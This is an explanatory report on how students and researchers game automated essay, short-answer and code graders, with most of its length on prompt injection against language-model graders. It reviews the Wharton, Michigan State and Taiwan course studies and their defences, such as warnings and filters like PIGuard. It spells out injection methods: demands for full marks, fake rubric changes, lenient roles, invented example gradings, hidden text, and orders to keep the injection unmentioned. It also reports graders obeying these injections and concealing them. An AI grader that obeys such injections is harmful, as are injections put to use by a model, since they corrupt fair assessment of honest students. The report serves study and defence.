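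They could also make the program reject nearly all the random letters by removing letter sequences and single words from its features. But honest students who misspell a correct answer would then lose credit more often, which matters if the test is meant to measure knowledge of science and not spelling. Adding features for sentence structure improved the rejection rate by less than 2 percentage points.

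Another option is to flag suspicious answers for a teacher before the grader sees them. Ding and colleagues tried a filter that flagged answers in which at least 86% of the words were missing from a dictionary. It worked well on strings of letters but also flagged 3.6% of real answers. A second filter, which looked for unfamiliar vocabulary, flagged more than half of the real answers, so a teacher would have saved little time by using the grader.

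Retraining helped Singla and colleagues' essay graders much less, improving results only slightly. The training set had equal numbers of original and altered essays, with the target scores of the altered ones lowered by the amount human readers had deducted. Essay graders may be harder to fix because they have to learn how many points to deduct for each kind of damage, whereas Ding and colleagues' invented answers all deserved zero.

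The best figures for several defences come from ACTA, the medical grader that marks an answer by finding the most similar one people have already marked. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues used 36,735 real answers to 71 questions from an end-of-semester exam at medical schools in the United States and Canada. Each question describes a patient and typically asks for the diagnosis. The researchers simulated three kinds of gaming: copying random words from the question, summarising the case without answering, and listing the correct diagnosis alongside plausible wrong ones.

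They retrained ACTA in two experiments. In the first, they added 70% of the trick answers of all three kinds to the training data and tested on the rest. In the second, they trained on two kinds and tested on the third, to see whether the grader would recognise a new kind of trick.

They also combined ACTA with other language models they had trained on the same answers. One version took the models' majority vote. The other used ridge regression, which learns how much weight to give each model while keeping the weights small. The table shows the percentage of trick answers each version marked correct.

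| | Words from the question | Case summary | Several diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 6.1 | 18.9 | 43.5 |
| Retrained on all three tricks | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| The same, with a majority vote | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| The same, with ridge regression | 1.4 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Retrained on the other two tricks | 6.7 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| The same, with a majority vote | 5.3 | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| The same, with ridge regression | 4.0 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

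Retraining made by far the biggest difference, and the grader's F1 score on real answers stayed at about 0.98. Combining models added little. The first experiment had only about 175 test answers with several diagnoses, so the improvement from 4.1% to 3.5% amounts to a single answer.

Retraining the grader on two of the tricks also reduced its acceptance of the third in two of the three cases. The acceptance rate for answers giving several diagnoses fell from 43.5% to 6.7%, although the grader had seen no such answers in training. But the rate for words copied from the question rose from 6.1% to 6.7%. The researchers say that training on the hardest trick markedly improved the defence against both of the others, but ACTA's figures show this only for case summaries.

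The example with content and length suggests why protection against a new trick is less reliable. Suppose a third cue, vocabulary, also matches content in every honest essay. Training on copied essays teaches the grader to ignore length, but a copied essay has the same vocabulary as the original, so the grader can still reward vocabulary in place of content. Voting helps only when the models make different mistakes. If none of them was trained on a trick, they may well all accept it. For several diagnoses, the vote accepted slightly more of the unseen trick answers than ACTA did alone.

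These rates also show when a trick would be worth using. Suppose a student has narrowed the diagnosis to three equally likely candidates, one of which is right. A single guess earns the mark 33% of the time. Listing all three earned it 43.5% of the time before retraining, so listing was the better choice. With two candidates, a single guess would succeed half the time and would be better than listing both.

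At the retrained scorer's rate of 4.1%, listing candidate answers would make sense only if the student had at least 25 equally likely ones. Even at the 6.7% rate for an unfamiliar trick, the student would need 15. A defence can therefore remove the incentive to list candidates without catching every trick answer.

It is less clear how retraining affects a student who has no idea of the diagnosis. If the exam doesn't penalize failed attempts, a case summary that succeeds 4% of the time is still slightly better than a blank answer and takes only a little effort.

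The researchers simulated all the trick answers, and they acknowledge that real students may behave differently. The results also vary with the details of the experiment, since an earlier study of a similar grader, which Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues summarise, found a success rate of 57% for listing several answers. Students can switch to another trick when one stops working, so a developer should repeat the search for the best combination of tricks after each round of retraining. The success rate of the earlier tricks may no longer show how fragile the grader is.

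Retraining could also harm honest students whose answers resemble trick answers. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues mention non-native speakers as a group that might suffer. A student who writes in fragments and borrows words from the question because of limited English may look much like one copying words at random. The overall F1 score would hardly change if a small group did worse, so developers should report results for such groups separately.

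The researchers also had GPT-4, which had no training on trick answers, grade a sample of 100 answers of each kind. It accepted only 1% of the answers with several diagnoses and 3% of the case summaries, but 11% of those with words copied from the question, nearly twice ACTA's original rate. GPT-4's explanations suggest this was because it sometimes worked out the diagnosis from the question and then gave the student credit for vague words that were consistent with it. A trained scorer that only compares answers with earlier ones can't make this mistake, because it lacks the medical knowledge to complete the student's answer.

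## Experiments with instructions hidden in answers to language-model graders

A language-model grader can obey a sentence in a student's answer that demands full marks, because its developers trained it to follow written instructions. Trained scorers such as e-rater and ACTA cannot follow instructions, so they treat the sentence as more text to score.

### Rubric and answer in one text

To grade an essay with a general language model, a teacher's software combines the task, the rubric, sometimes a sample answer, and the student's essay into one text, called the prompt. The model processes the prompt as a single sequence of words and continues it with a score. Markers can show where the essay begins and ends, but they are also text, so a student can imitate them. The model can infer whether the teacher or the student wrote a sentence only from the sentence's wording and position.

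Programmers have known about this type of fault for decades. In *When AI Is Fooled*, Milani and colleagues (2025) compare prompt injection with database attacks in which someone types a command into a form meant only for data. They attribute both to software that does not check user input. They also note that OWASP, a project that ranks software risks, puts prompt injection first on its 2025 list for applications built on language models.

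Instructions hidden in an answer can raise its score substantially when the grader's prompt has no protection against them. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* reports that one forceful instruction inside an essay raised its score by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, with increases ranging from 2 to 16 points.

### Kinds of injection

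The simplest injection orders the grader to award full marks. Others make a false claim about the task, for example that the teacher has changed the rubric, the model answer or the question. Some give the grader a new role, such as that of a lenient teacher, and some use flattery or appeals to fairness. An injection can also contain no order, only invented examples in which poor answers receive top marks. Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026), in *Beyond Unit Tests*, mention answers that recite the grading criteria. Such answers are hard to distinguish from honest attempts to cover the rubric.

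If a teacher might look at the answer, the student also has to hide the injection. A word processor can make text invisible on the page while leaving it in the file that the model receives, and Milani and colleagues stress that this takes no technical skill. In a program, the injection can go into a comment, which doesn't change how the program runs, so a grader that only runs tests would not be affected.

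Most of these injections can be used in any answer, so a student can copy one from a classmate and paste it in with almost no effort.

### The Wharton study

A large experiment reported in *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), from the Wharton School, found that hidden instructions were little cause for concern with the best models. The experiment used 72 papers by university students and 72 much longer research papers. Language models scored each paper from 0 to 10 on a five-part rubric.

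The researchers tested each paper in its original form and in six versions with an injection. The injection was either a single sentence or a long paragraph presented as overriding all earlier instructions, placed at the beginning, middle or end of the paper. They used three families of frontier models (the most capable on the market): Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, the last in two settings. Each model graded each version ten times. This gives 40,320 gradings, consistent with the roughly 40,000 the researchers report. GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model, produced about 10,000 more.

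Across the three frontier families, an injection raised the score by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point out of 10. No version had much effect on Claude Opus 4.5, and the effects on GPT-5.2 were too small to matter. But the long paragraph raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores for the research papers by more than 10 percentage points when placed at the beginning or in the middle, though injections at the end had no effect.

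GPT-4o mini scored papers with hidden instructions nearly 20 percentage points higher on average. Instructions written as a long paragraph were up to six times as effective as a single sentence. The paragraph worked best at the end of the paper, but Gemini 3 Pro ignored it there. A student who doesn't know which model the school uses therefore can't be sure where to put the instructions, but could put them in several places.

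These averages are trustworthy because the models also graded the original papers ten times, so random variation in the two sets of scores largely cancels out. As with other tricks, though, a few papers may have gained much more than the average. The average gain would also be 2.6 percentage points if one paper in 20 gained about five points and the rest gained nothing.

The frontier models seldom mentioned the injections (1.4% of trials), even when they resisted them, and GPT-4o mini never did. At a rate of 1.4%, a teacher would need about 50 injected papers for an even chance that the grader mentions at least one injection. The models mentioned the single sentence more often (2.3%) than the long paragraph (0.6%), perhaps because the paragraph ended with an instruction not to mention it.

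Students are deterred less when graders don't report injections, because a student whose injection fails gets an ordinary mark and no accusation, and can try a different one the following week. Wanjura and colleagues suggest having another model review the grading transcripts when the stakes are high. They also warn that they tested only simple plain-text injections that nobody had refined by trial and error.

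### The Michigan State study

Two months later, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) at Michigan State University reached a much gloomier conclusion. Their paper, *Important** You should give me full credits!*, used 30 questions on artificial intelligence, chemistry, earth science and essay writing, with 100 real student answers to each. They assumed a student who submits once, sees only a final score and knows neither the model nor the rubric. The student also doesn't know the questions in advance, so the researchers added the same text to answers to different questions.

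They prepared this text in three ways:

- **By hand.** They wrote five short injections of the kinds a student might think of, including a plain order, a false change to the rubric and a lenient role.
- **By machine.** A second language model proposed an injection, Gemini 3 Flash graded practice answers that contained it, and the second model used the scores to propose a better one. The researchers kept the best.
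- **By example.** They put 32 invented gradings in front of the answer, each giving full marks to a student's answer regardless of its quality, with a glowing explanation. Real grading prompts often include worked examples to show the model how strict to be, and the invented ones exploit this.

Over five graders and all three methods, the average attack success rate, which counts any rise in the score, was 56.9%.

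Some graders were much easier to manipulate than others. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the handwritten injections raised the score of every answer, by 40% to 83% of the scale depending on the subject. With Gemini 3 Flash, they succeeded on 84% to 91% of answers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, both the handwritten and the machine-written injections had success rates below 10% in every subject, but the invented examples raised scores on 20% to 72% of answers.

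The machine-written injections did worse than the handwritten ones on most graders. Li and colleagues think this is because a score alone doesn't show why an attempt failed. If so, a school can make injections harder to improve by withholding the grader's explanations, but this would also deprive honest students of feedback.

A student could paste the 32 invented examples into homework as easily as a single sentence, but would struggle to memorise them and type them out in an exam.

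### Why the two studies disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Wharton mainly tested flagship models, while Michigan State tested cheaper versions from the same companies and two small open models. The studies agree fairly well where they overlap. Both found that Claude models resist plain instructions and that small models are strongly affected. A school that pays for thousands of gradings has reason to choose a cheap model, so the Michigan State results may be closer to what a student would meet in practice.

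The type of injection also matters. Wharton did not test invented examples, the one method that worked on Claude. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), a study of language models that review research papers, the wording of an injection had the largest effect, followed by its position. The most effective wording almost completely determined Gemini 3 Flash's scores, while other wordings had much less effect. GPT-5.4's scores changed little. Testing only one or two wordings can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

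Milani and colleagues used 32 real answers from a business examination at Hong Kong Baptist University to test six popular chatbots in their default settings in August 2025, including ChatGPT with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In preliminary trials, some chatbots gave the mark requested in the injection but revealed the request in their comments, or wrote comments that didn't fit the mark. The researchers refined the injection by adding instructions to prevent both problems.

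When a chatbot graded one answer at a time, the refined injections always produced the target result, whether a pass or a mark in the top band. Those targeting the top band raised scores by 3.8 to 5.6 points out of 12. But when the chatbot graded all the answers in one session, the injections reached the top band only 9% to 63% of the time. Grading in batches still isn't a good defence, because the chatbots became more lenient with everyone, and four of the six no longer failed any honest answers.

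The evidence gives teachers no reason to rely on long assignments for protection against injections, although an injection makes up a smaller share of a long paper than of a short answer and so might have less influence there. Gemini 3 Pro was more vulnerable on the long research papers than on the student papers. In the Michigan State study, the handwritten injections raised GPT-5-mini's scores on 68% of the short answers about artificial intelligence and on 99% of the essays, which ran from 150 to 550 words. *LongPIBench* (2026), a set of tests for injections in long documents, also shows that length changes how well attacks and defences work, and that short tests can miss weaknesses.

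The Wharton study measured the average rise in score, while the Michigan State study measured how often the score rose. If an injection added 0.2 points out of 10 to every paper, the average rise would be only 2 percentage points but the success rate would be 100%, so a small effect can look large by Michigan State's measure. However, Li and colleagues also report average changes, which differ just as widely between graders. With Gemini 3 Flash, the handwritten injections added an average of 20% to 76% of the scale, depending on the subject. With Claude, the average change ranged from a loss of about 6% to a gain of about 2%.

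### Ordinary variation between gradings

A score can also rise without any injection, because many language models give slightly different answers each time. Hajizada and colleagues measured this for a grader they used in a machine-learning course at Carnegie Mellon University in Qatar. They had four models grade the same homework from 23 students five times.

| Model | Students with the same total in all five gradings | Largest difference for one student |
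|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 1 point |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48% | 3 points |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 5 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 13% | 6.5 points |

GPT-5-mini was also one of the Michigan State graders. The homework totals combine several questions, so they vary more than the score on a single question, but the table still shows that a score can rise after an injection without the injection causing the rise.

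Li and colleagues graded each answer five times to reduce the effect of chance. Averaging gives a more precise estimate of the average rise in score, but it can make a success rate less reliable. If a grader is equally likely to give a borderline answer 2 or 3 points and grades the unchanged answer twice, the second score is higher 25% of the time. With two sets of five gradings, the second average is higher 38% of the time, because even a difference of 0.2 points counts as a rise.

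The success rate for answers resubmitted without an injection would settle how much this matters. Li and colleagues don't report that rate, but other figures in their study help. On the short answers about artificial intelligence, the machine-written injections "succeeded" with GPT-5-mini 29% of the time. The average rise was only 3% of the scale, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so many of these successes may well be due to chance.

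Other figures suggest that chance plays a smaller part. When the researchers added a warning to the grading prompt, the scores of ordinary answers changed by less than 1%. If the grader awards whole points on a scale from 0 to 4, the smallest change in an average of five gradings is 5% of the scale. An average change below 1% would therefore mean that at most a fifth of the scores changed, and presumably only about half of those went up.

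Claude's low success rates support the same conclusion, but less clearly. Its average scores sometimes fell after an injection, perhaps because it marked those answers down, and these falls could have hidden some random rises.

The 56.9% figure is therefore probably somewhat too high as a measure of the injections' effect. But chance cannot explain why all of Llama's scores rose, or why Gemini 3 Flash's scores rose by up to three quarters of the scale after injection.

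The lack of a baseline is a more serious problem in *How to Trick Your AI TA*, a study of code grading by Sahoo, Majhi and colleagues (2025). They put injections into incorrect student programs and had six models grade them out of 100. They counted an injection as successful if the score ended up more than 15% above the correct one. The average success rate across 17 kinds of injection was 31%. Injections that gave the grader a lenient role succeeded 88% of the time and left scores about 51 points above the correct ones, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

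For eight of the other kinds of injection, the average score was slightly below the correct one, yet success rates were still 12% to 24%. The study compared the model's scores with the correct scores, not with the model's own scores for the unaltered programs. A model that is too generous to a fifth of wrong programs would therefore show a 20% success rate even if the injection did nothing. The study gives good evidence that a lenient role works on these models, but little evidence about most of the other methods.

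### Warning the grader

The easiest defence is to add a warning to the grading prompt. Li and colleagues tried four such warnings. One marked off the student's answer and told the model beforehand to treat everything inside the markers as material to grade. Another listed common manipulations to ignore. A third came at the end of the prompt and repeated that only the official rubric counted. The fourth combined the other three.

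They also tried a filter, a separate model that checks each answer for injections before the grader receives it. The table shows how often injections still raised the score. The figures without a defence are simple averages over the four sets of questions.

| Grader | Handwritten, no defence | Handwritten, with warning | Handwritten, with filter | Invented examples, with warning | Invented examples, with filter |
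|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 77% | 54% | 6% | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 56% | 22% | 56% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 3% | 1% | 40% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60% | 23% | 4% | 84% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 95% | 7% | 73% | 18% |

Warnings helped against handwritten injections on most graders, but hardly at all on Llama. They did little against invented examples on the two graders where the comparison is easiest. With a warning, the success rate fell from about 85% to 84% on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and from 47% to 40% on Claude. Invented examples don't tell the grader to do anything, so a warning against instructions in the answer may not seem to apply to them.

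The position of the warning may also matter. Li and colleagues measured Qwen3-4B's attention, which indicates how much weight the model gives to each earlier sentence as it writes. An injection drew more attention than the rubric. The warning placed before the answer cut attention to the injection by about 55%, compared with 28% and 32% for the two placed after the answer. They suggest that the early warning works better because it shapes how the model interprets the injection. This is plausible, but they looked at only one small model, and attention is an imperfect guide to what determines a score.

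Extra text in a prompt can also have side effects. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a short preamble telling the grader to be strict made 14 of 17 open models misgrade a computer-vision examination by an average of at least 8 points out of 35, and three models stopped grading. Two sentences about withholding credit caused these failures. The Michigan State warnings were about the source of the text and hardly changed honest students' scores, but a teacher who writes a new warning should try it on ordinary answers first.

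### Filtering the answers

The filter in the table, PIGuard, worked much better than the warnings. It caught 94% of the handwritten injections, 88% of the machine-written ones and 78% of the invented examples. Another filter, OSS-Guard, caught 96% of the handwritten injections but only 7% of the machine-written ones and 3% of the invented examples. A developer who tested both filters only on the familiar, handwritten injections would have thought OSS-Guard was better.

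PIGuard was also less reliable on long answers. Among the answers that GPT-5-mini graded, PIGuard caught all the handwritten injections in the three sets of shorter answers, but only 75% of those in the essays.

With the PIGuard filter in place, invented examples still raised between 15% and 23% of scores. These results are slightly optimistic because whenever the filter caught an injection, the researchers gave the answer the score it had received without one. A real school would have to remove the injection first or ask a teacher to grade the answer.

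A person should read the flagged answers, because some may be honest. PIGuard's figures imply that it flagged roughly 0.4% of ordinary answers in the test with handwritten injections. If ten of 1,000 answers contained such an injection, the filter would catch about nine and also flag about four honest answers, so nearly a third of the flagged students would be innocent. A teacher could read all 13 answers in little time.

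Some successful injections are easy to spot afterwards by reading the grader's explanation. Li and colleagues found that when an injection succeeded, the model often wrote that it was following an updated instruction. But an injection can also tell the model not to mention the new instruction, as the long paragraph in the Wharton study did.

Ordinary software can remove some injections without a model's judgement. The grader in Qatar strips out invisible characters and replaces copies of the markers that separate the answer from the instructions. It also moves any score outside the permitted range to the nearest limit, but this doesn't help against a student who wants full marks, which are within the range. In a small test with these defences on, injections did not raise GPT-4.1's scores, but they raised GPT-4.1-mini's on one of three questions. An instructor in that course reviewed every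 score before release, so a successful injection would also have had to escape the instructor's notice.

### Newer models

The most recent models resist simple injections well. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested several models released in the summer and autumn of 2026. Each model had to pick the better of two answers, and Subramanian added a note addressed to the evaluator in the worse one. The table shows how often each model changed its verdict in the cases it had judged correctly without the note.

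| Model | Correct verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% |

Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap model, so resistance to hidden instructions is no longer limited to companies' top models. But Qwen3.5-4B, which a school could run on its own computer without sending students' work to a company, was as easy to fool as many older models.

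These results don't carry over directly to student work. A note counted as a success only if it overturned the model's preference, while a student may need only one more mark. The models were also instructed to ignore such notes, and Subramanian didn't test invented examples, which had been the most effective method against Claude a few months earlier.

He also tested 14 "decision models", a new type that returns a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text. Their much lower cost than large models would make them attractive for grading. The note reversed fewer than 5% of correct verdicts for five of them and between 17% and 49% for the other nine. Accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict resistance to the note. DReX-Max and Mercury-Decide were both among the three most accurate models, but the note reversed none of DReX-Max's correct verdicts and almost half of Mercury-Decide's.

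## What students did when their course work was graded by machine

In experiments, people attacked graders because researchers asked them to. Finding out how many students would do it for their own marks requires using a grader in a real course. The best record comes from National Taiwan University, where a language model graded a class of more than 1,000 students in spring 2024.

### A grader that students could use 80 times

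The course was Hung-yi Lee's Introduction to Generative AI. Of its 1,028 students, about 80% studied electrical engineering or computer science, and most of the others came from the liberal arts college. *Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator* (Chiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the teaching team used GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model, to grade six of the ten assignments. For each assignment, the team wrote a prompt containing the task, the criteria and a space for the student's answer. They instructed the model to explain its reasoning and then write the score in a fixed format, so that a short program could extract it.

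Students received the prompt and free use of the grader. MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, gave each student credit worth 50 US cents a day on its platform. Each grading cost 5 to 9 cents, so a student could have an answer graded about 80 times during a two-week assignment. Students then submitted whichever result they preferred, and its score became their mark.

The staff had considered running the grader themselves after the deadline, but the class was too large for them to handle all the complaints. Under the arrangement they chose, students who disagreed with a result could get another one. In an end-of-term survey, students rated this arrangement the most acceptable of several options, but it was also the easiest to exploit. More than half of the engineering and computer science students found it unacceptable to have no access to the grader or its prompt.

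### Better scores for the same answer

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can give the same answer a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next. About 150 students mentioned this in the survey, and one compared it to "spinning a slot machine". A student could rerun the grader on an unchanged answer and hand in the highest score.

The gain can be large. Suppose an answer deserves 7 out of 10. The grader gives it a 7 half the time, a 6 or an 8 23% of the time each, and a 5 or a 9 2% of the time each. The grader is right on average, but the student hands in only the best result. With these invented numbers, the mark rises as follows.

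| Number of gradings | Average of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 7.9 |
| 20 | 8.3 |
| 80 | 8.8 |

Chiang and colleagues suggest lowering the daily quota, but it would have to be very low, because almost half of the gain in the example comes from the first four reruns. Their other suggestion, that staff grade each answer several times and take the average, seems better because nobody could then pick the lucky result.

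The staff could also have switched off most of the randomness but decided against it. The web versions of most models didn't offer the setting. GPT-4 also often wrote the score in the wrong format, as just over half of the students who answered the survey had found, and without randomness a rerun would probably have repeated the mistake. Newer models' grades still vary too, as the repeated gradings in the Qatar course showed.

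Rerunning the grader is a borderline case of gaming, because the student doesn't change the answer and the course rules allowed it. It also helped students who had been unlucky the first time. About 22% of respondents had seen the grader give scores that were too low, and 12% had seen scores that were too high. But once students can choose among results, their marks partly measure how often they were willing to rerun the grader.

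### How many tried to manipulate the grader

The survey also asked students on which assignments, if any, they had tried to manipulate the grader for a higher score. Students took the survey as part of an assignment and got credit whatever they answered. Of the 838 who let the researchers use their responses, 47% said they had tried at least once. The rate was 51% among engineering and computer science students and 27% among liberal arts students. These figures imply that roughly half of the 89 respondents from other colleges had also tried, so interest extended well beyond programmers.

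The 190 missing students don't change the result much. The rate for the whole class would be 38% if none of them had tried and 57% if all of them had. These rates count students who tried a trick, and Chiang and colleagues don't report how many attempts succeeded. Some students may have tried one out of curiosity and then handed in an honest result.

Students tried to trick the grader on all six assignments, and the highest rate was 44%, on an essay assignment. That assignment required them to have a language model such as ChatGPT write two essays, one in English and one in Chinese, so honest work took little effort. Under the payoff inequality, this makes gaming less attractive, but the inequality also depends on how many marks honest work adds. Some students complained that the top score seemed out of reach, or that following the grader's comments didn't raise their mark. Students who see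 no honest way to get the last point have more reason to try a trick.

With the students' consent, Chiang and colleagues published five of the manipulated English essay submissions and had the grader score each one 20 times. Only the last of the five contained a normal essay.

| Type of manipulation | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Plain request for full marks | 8.5 |
| Invented rule that rewards a certain word | 3.6 |
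| Request that the grader write the essay itself | 6.3 |
| Easy extra task, with the better result to count | 10 |
| Normal essay with a changed marking scale | 94 |

Simply asking for full marks sometimes worked by accident. In one response, GPT-4 declined to give full marks because there was no essay to grade, but it repeated the requested score. The program that searched the response for a score could then pick up that number. Better software might have prevented this, and a check that rejected impossible scores would have caught the 94.

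The average score of 3.6 understates how well the invented rule could work, because scores ranged from 0 to 10 and students could rerun a trick just as they could an honest answer.

### Detection and a revised prompt

After the essay deadline, the staff gave GPT-4 each student's answer, the criteria and the original result, and asked whether the student had tried to manipulate the grader. GPT-4 flagged about 44% of students, which matches the share who admitted trying on that assignment. Chiang and colleagues conclude that this manipulation is easy to detect afterwards.

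The matching totals are encouraging, but they don't show that the check flagged the right students. If 44 students in a class of 100 had used a trick, a check that caught 36 of them and wrongly flagged eight others would also flag 44. Someone would have to compare the names of the flagged students with the names of those who used a trick to know whether the check is good enough to use against individual students.

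The staff left all the scores as they were. They expected resentment if they lowered scores because of a check they had not told students about. Announcing the check for later assignments would have let students practise against it as well as the grader. The staff had also chosen not to ban manipulation because they considered the weaknesses of language-model graders an important topic for the course.

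The course staff tried to strengthen the prompt. The essay prompt had already ended with an instruction to ignore any changes to the criteria. For the last assignment, a summary of a lecture video, the staff added one sentence before the student's text and one after it to mark where it began and ended. They also told the model to treat requests for marks as off-topic. The new prompt resisted the five published tricks, but students reported that the grader was "still ridiculously vulnerable". One answer imitated the layout of the grading rules and added an invented rule that was worth full marks on its own.

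This defence's failure isn't surprising, because the staff had built it against tricks they had already seen, and the students could read the new prompt and keep trying until something worked.

### How far the Taiwanese figures apply elsewhere

Nobody in this course risked a penalty. A ban would probably have lowered the 47%, but we can't estimate by how much from this course. The course's subject must have raised the figure, because students who choose a course on generative AI are more likely to know about prompt injection and find it interesting, and one assignment was about the safety of language models. The 27% among liberal arts students may be a better guide to an ordinary class, although they took the same course and had also agreed to AI grading when they enrolled.

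Self-reports can undercount or overcount attempts to manipulate the grader. Some students may have hidden an attempt from the course staff, even though they were promised that the survey would not affect their grades. Others may have claimed one because it sounded clever in a class where manipulation was a respectable subject.

GPT-4-turbo is also an old model. In the 2026 experiment by Wharton Generative AI Labs, most of the frontier models hardly responded to simple instructions hidden in papers, so the scores in the table would probably be much lower today. The share of students who try to trick the grader depends less on the model, because they have to try a trick before they know whether it works. But if the tricks stopped working, fewer students would hear about them from friends.

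### Keyword lists on Edgenuity

Students had gamed a far simpler grader four years earlier. Edgenuity, which sells online courses to American secondary schools, used an algorithm to mark short answers. Six months into the pandemic, more than 20,000 schools were using Edgenuity, including those in 20 of the country's 25 largest districts, according to Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*.

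Lazare Simmons, a 12-year-old in Los Angeles, got 50% on his first history assignment, according to Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades*. He told his mother, Dana Simmons, that the mark had appeared less than a second after he submitted his answers, and she realised that no teacher could have read them. Simmons, a history professor at the University of California, then worked out by trial and error how to get high marks from the algorithm. A couple of sentences followed by a list of relevant terms earned full marks on every assignment, and she said that her son had gone from an F to an A+ "without learning a thing".

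Edgenuity had more or less explained the trick on its own website. The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm* quotes the rule for questions marked by keyword: an answer with none of the keywords gets 0%, and an answer with at least one gets 100%. Extra words can therefore never lower the score. If each term that a pupil thinks of has a 10% chance of being a keyword, then one term earns the mark 10% of the time and a list of 20 earns it 88% of the time. (Since the rule gives no partial marks, Lazare's 50% was presumably an average over several questions.)

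Other pupils had found similar methods. Some copied the question into the answer box and got a perfect score. One used keywords when "completely clueless" about a question, and said this worked more often than not. Another could usually find the keywords online but didn't use them in every answer, to hide the trick. Teachers could review the algorithm's marks, but the pupils didn't think their teachers were doing so.

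All of these accounts go back to one article in The Verge, a technology news site, which spoke to only a few people. They show that children with no technical knowledge could find a universal trick and that at least one of them tried not to get caught, but not how common this was. Short answers were only a small part of the work on Edgenuity, so the effect on final grades may have been small.

### Courses with human readers

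Poličar and colleagues saw no attempts to manipulate the language models in the bioinformatics course in Ljubljana, which took place the winter after the Taiwanese one. Most of its students were taking a master's degree in computer science, so a lack of skill can't explain the difference.

| | Taiwan, spring 2024 | Ljubljana, winter 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradings per answer | About 80 | One, after the deadline |
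| Grading prompt | Open to students | Secret |
| Answers read by a person before grading | None | A quarter, at random |
| Rule against manipulation | None | None |
| Attempts to manipulate | 47% of respondents | None observed |

Human assistants found no obvious instructions to the grader in the 670 answers they read, which the course had assigned to them at random. If as few as 0.45% of all answers had contained such an instruction, a random sample of that size would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. The true number was therefore probably no more than about a dozen among some 2,700 answers. This estimate covers only instructions that a reader would notice. The assistants might have mistaken an answer padded with likely keywords for clumsy writing.

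It is harder to say why the students behaved so well. The two courses differed in several ways, and Poličar and colleagues had also put protective instructions in their prompts, which students couldn't see. The human readers and the lack of any chance to test a trick are both plausible explanations. I'd guess both mattered, but separating their effects would require a course that changed one of these conditions at a time.

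Of the 42 students in Ljubljana who answered a final survey, 92% said they had used language models on their assignments. They considered this somewhat fairer when a language model graded them (4.2 on a five-point scale) than when a human assistant did (3.8). The difference may not mean much with so few respondents, but it would make sense for students to feel less obliged to write every word themselves if no person will read their work.

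The more recent courses provide less evidence of what students did. In Qatar, the 24 students in one course knew that a language model was grading four of their assessments in spring 2026, but Hajizada and colleagues tested prompt injection only on synthetic answers, so their results do not show how many students would have tried it.

Brinnae Bent, who teaches AI and cybersecurity at Duke University, told students to manipulate a chatbot into giving them a good grade. The chatbot had instructions never to award an A, and whatever grade it gave them counted. She describes the results in OpenAI's *The assignment was to hack the grader*. Some students pleaded or boasted about their efforts, while others gave the chatbot a new role or disguised the grade as a sum. Bent gives no success rates, and because she invited the students to cheat, the exercise doesn't measure how many would do so uninvited.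 The chatbot ran on GPT-4o mini, the model that hidden instructions affected most in the Wharton experiment.

### Students and code graders

The published accounts from programming courses mostly concern students who handed in a correct program that somebody else wrote, a simpler deception than storing the expected outputs.

*The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) draws on seven semesters of a course at Purdue University. Students could fix and resubmit each program until it passed all the tests. Every semester, 10 to 20 students, roughly 10% to 20% of the class, submitted code that was not their own. After GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT appeared, the instructor saw more programs whose style didn't match the student's earlier work. The grader had scored these programs correctly, so a more robust grader wouldn't have helped.

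Language models have made this kind of deception very easy. *ChatGPT Solves All Tested Qiskit Homework Assignments* (2026) describes tests on homework about programming quantum computers. The graders kept their reference answers hidden, but ChatGPT could work out the right results from the instructions alone. When a program failed, pasting the error message back into the chat usually fixed it. A student with such a tool has little reason to spend time fooling the tests. The assignments also asked for short written reflections, but the graders checked only that these were present or long enough, so any text of sufficient length would have passed.

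Automatic grading can also stop a trick that works on human graders. *CodEval* (2022) reports that students sometimes handed in faulty code on purpose, because graders would ask them to resubmit it and this gave them extra time. The software compiled and tested each program as soon as the student uploaded it, so handing in a faulty file no longer gained them time.

None of these accounts gives the number of programs that students wrote specifically to exploit the tests. The lack of a count is weak evidence that such programs are rare, because an instructor who looks only at the test results would see that they had passed.

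### Hidden instructions in research manuscripts

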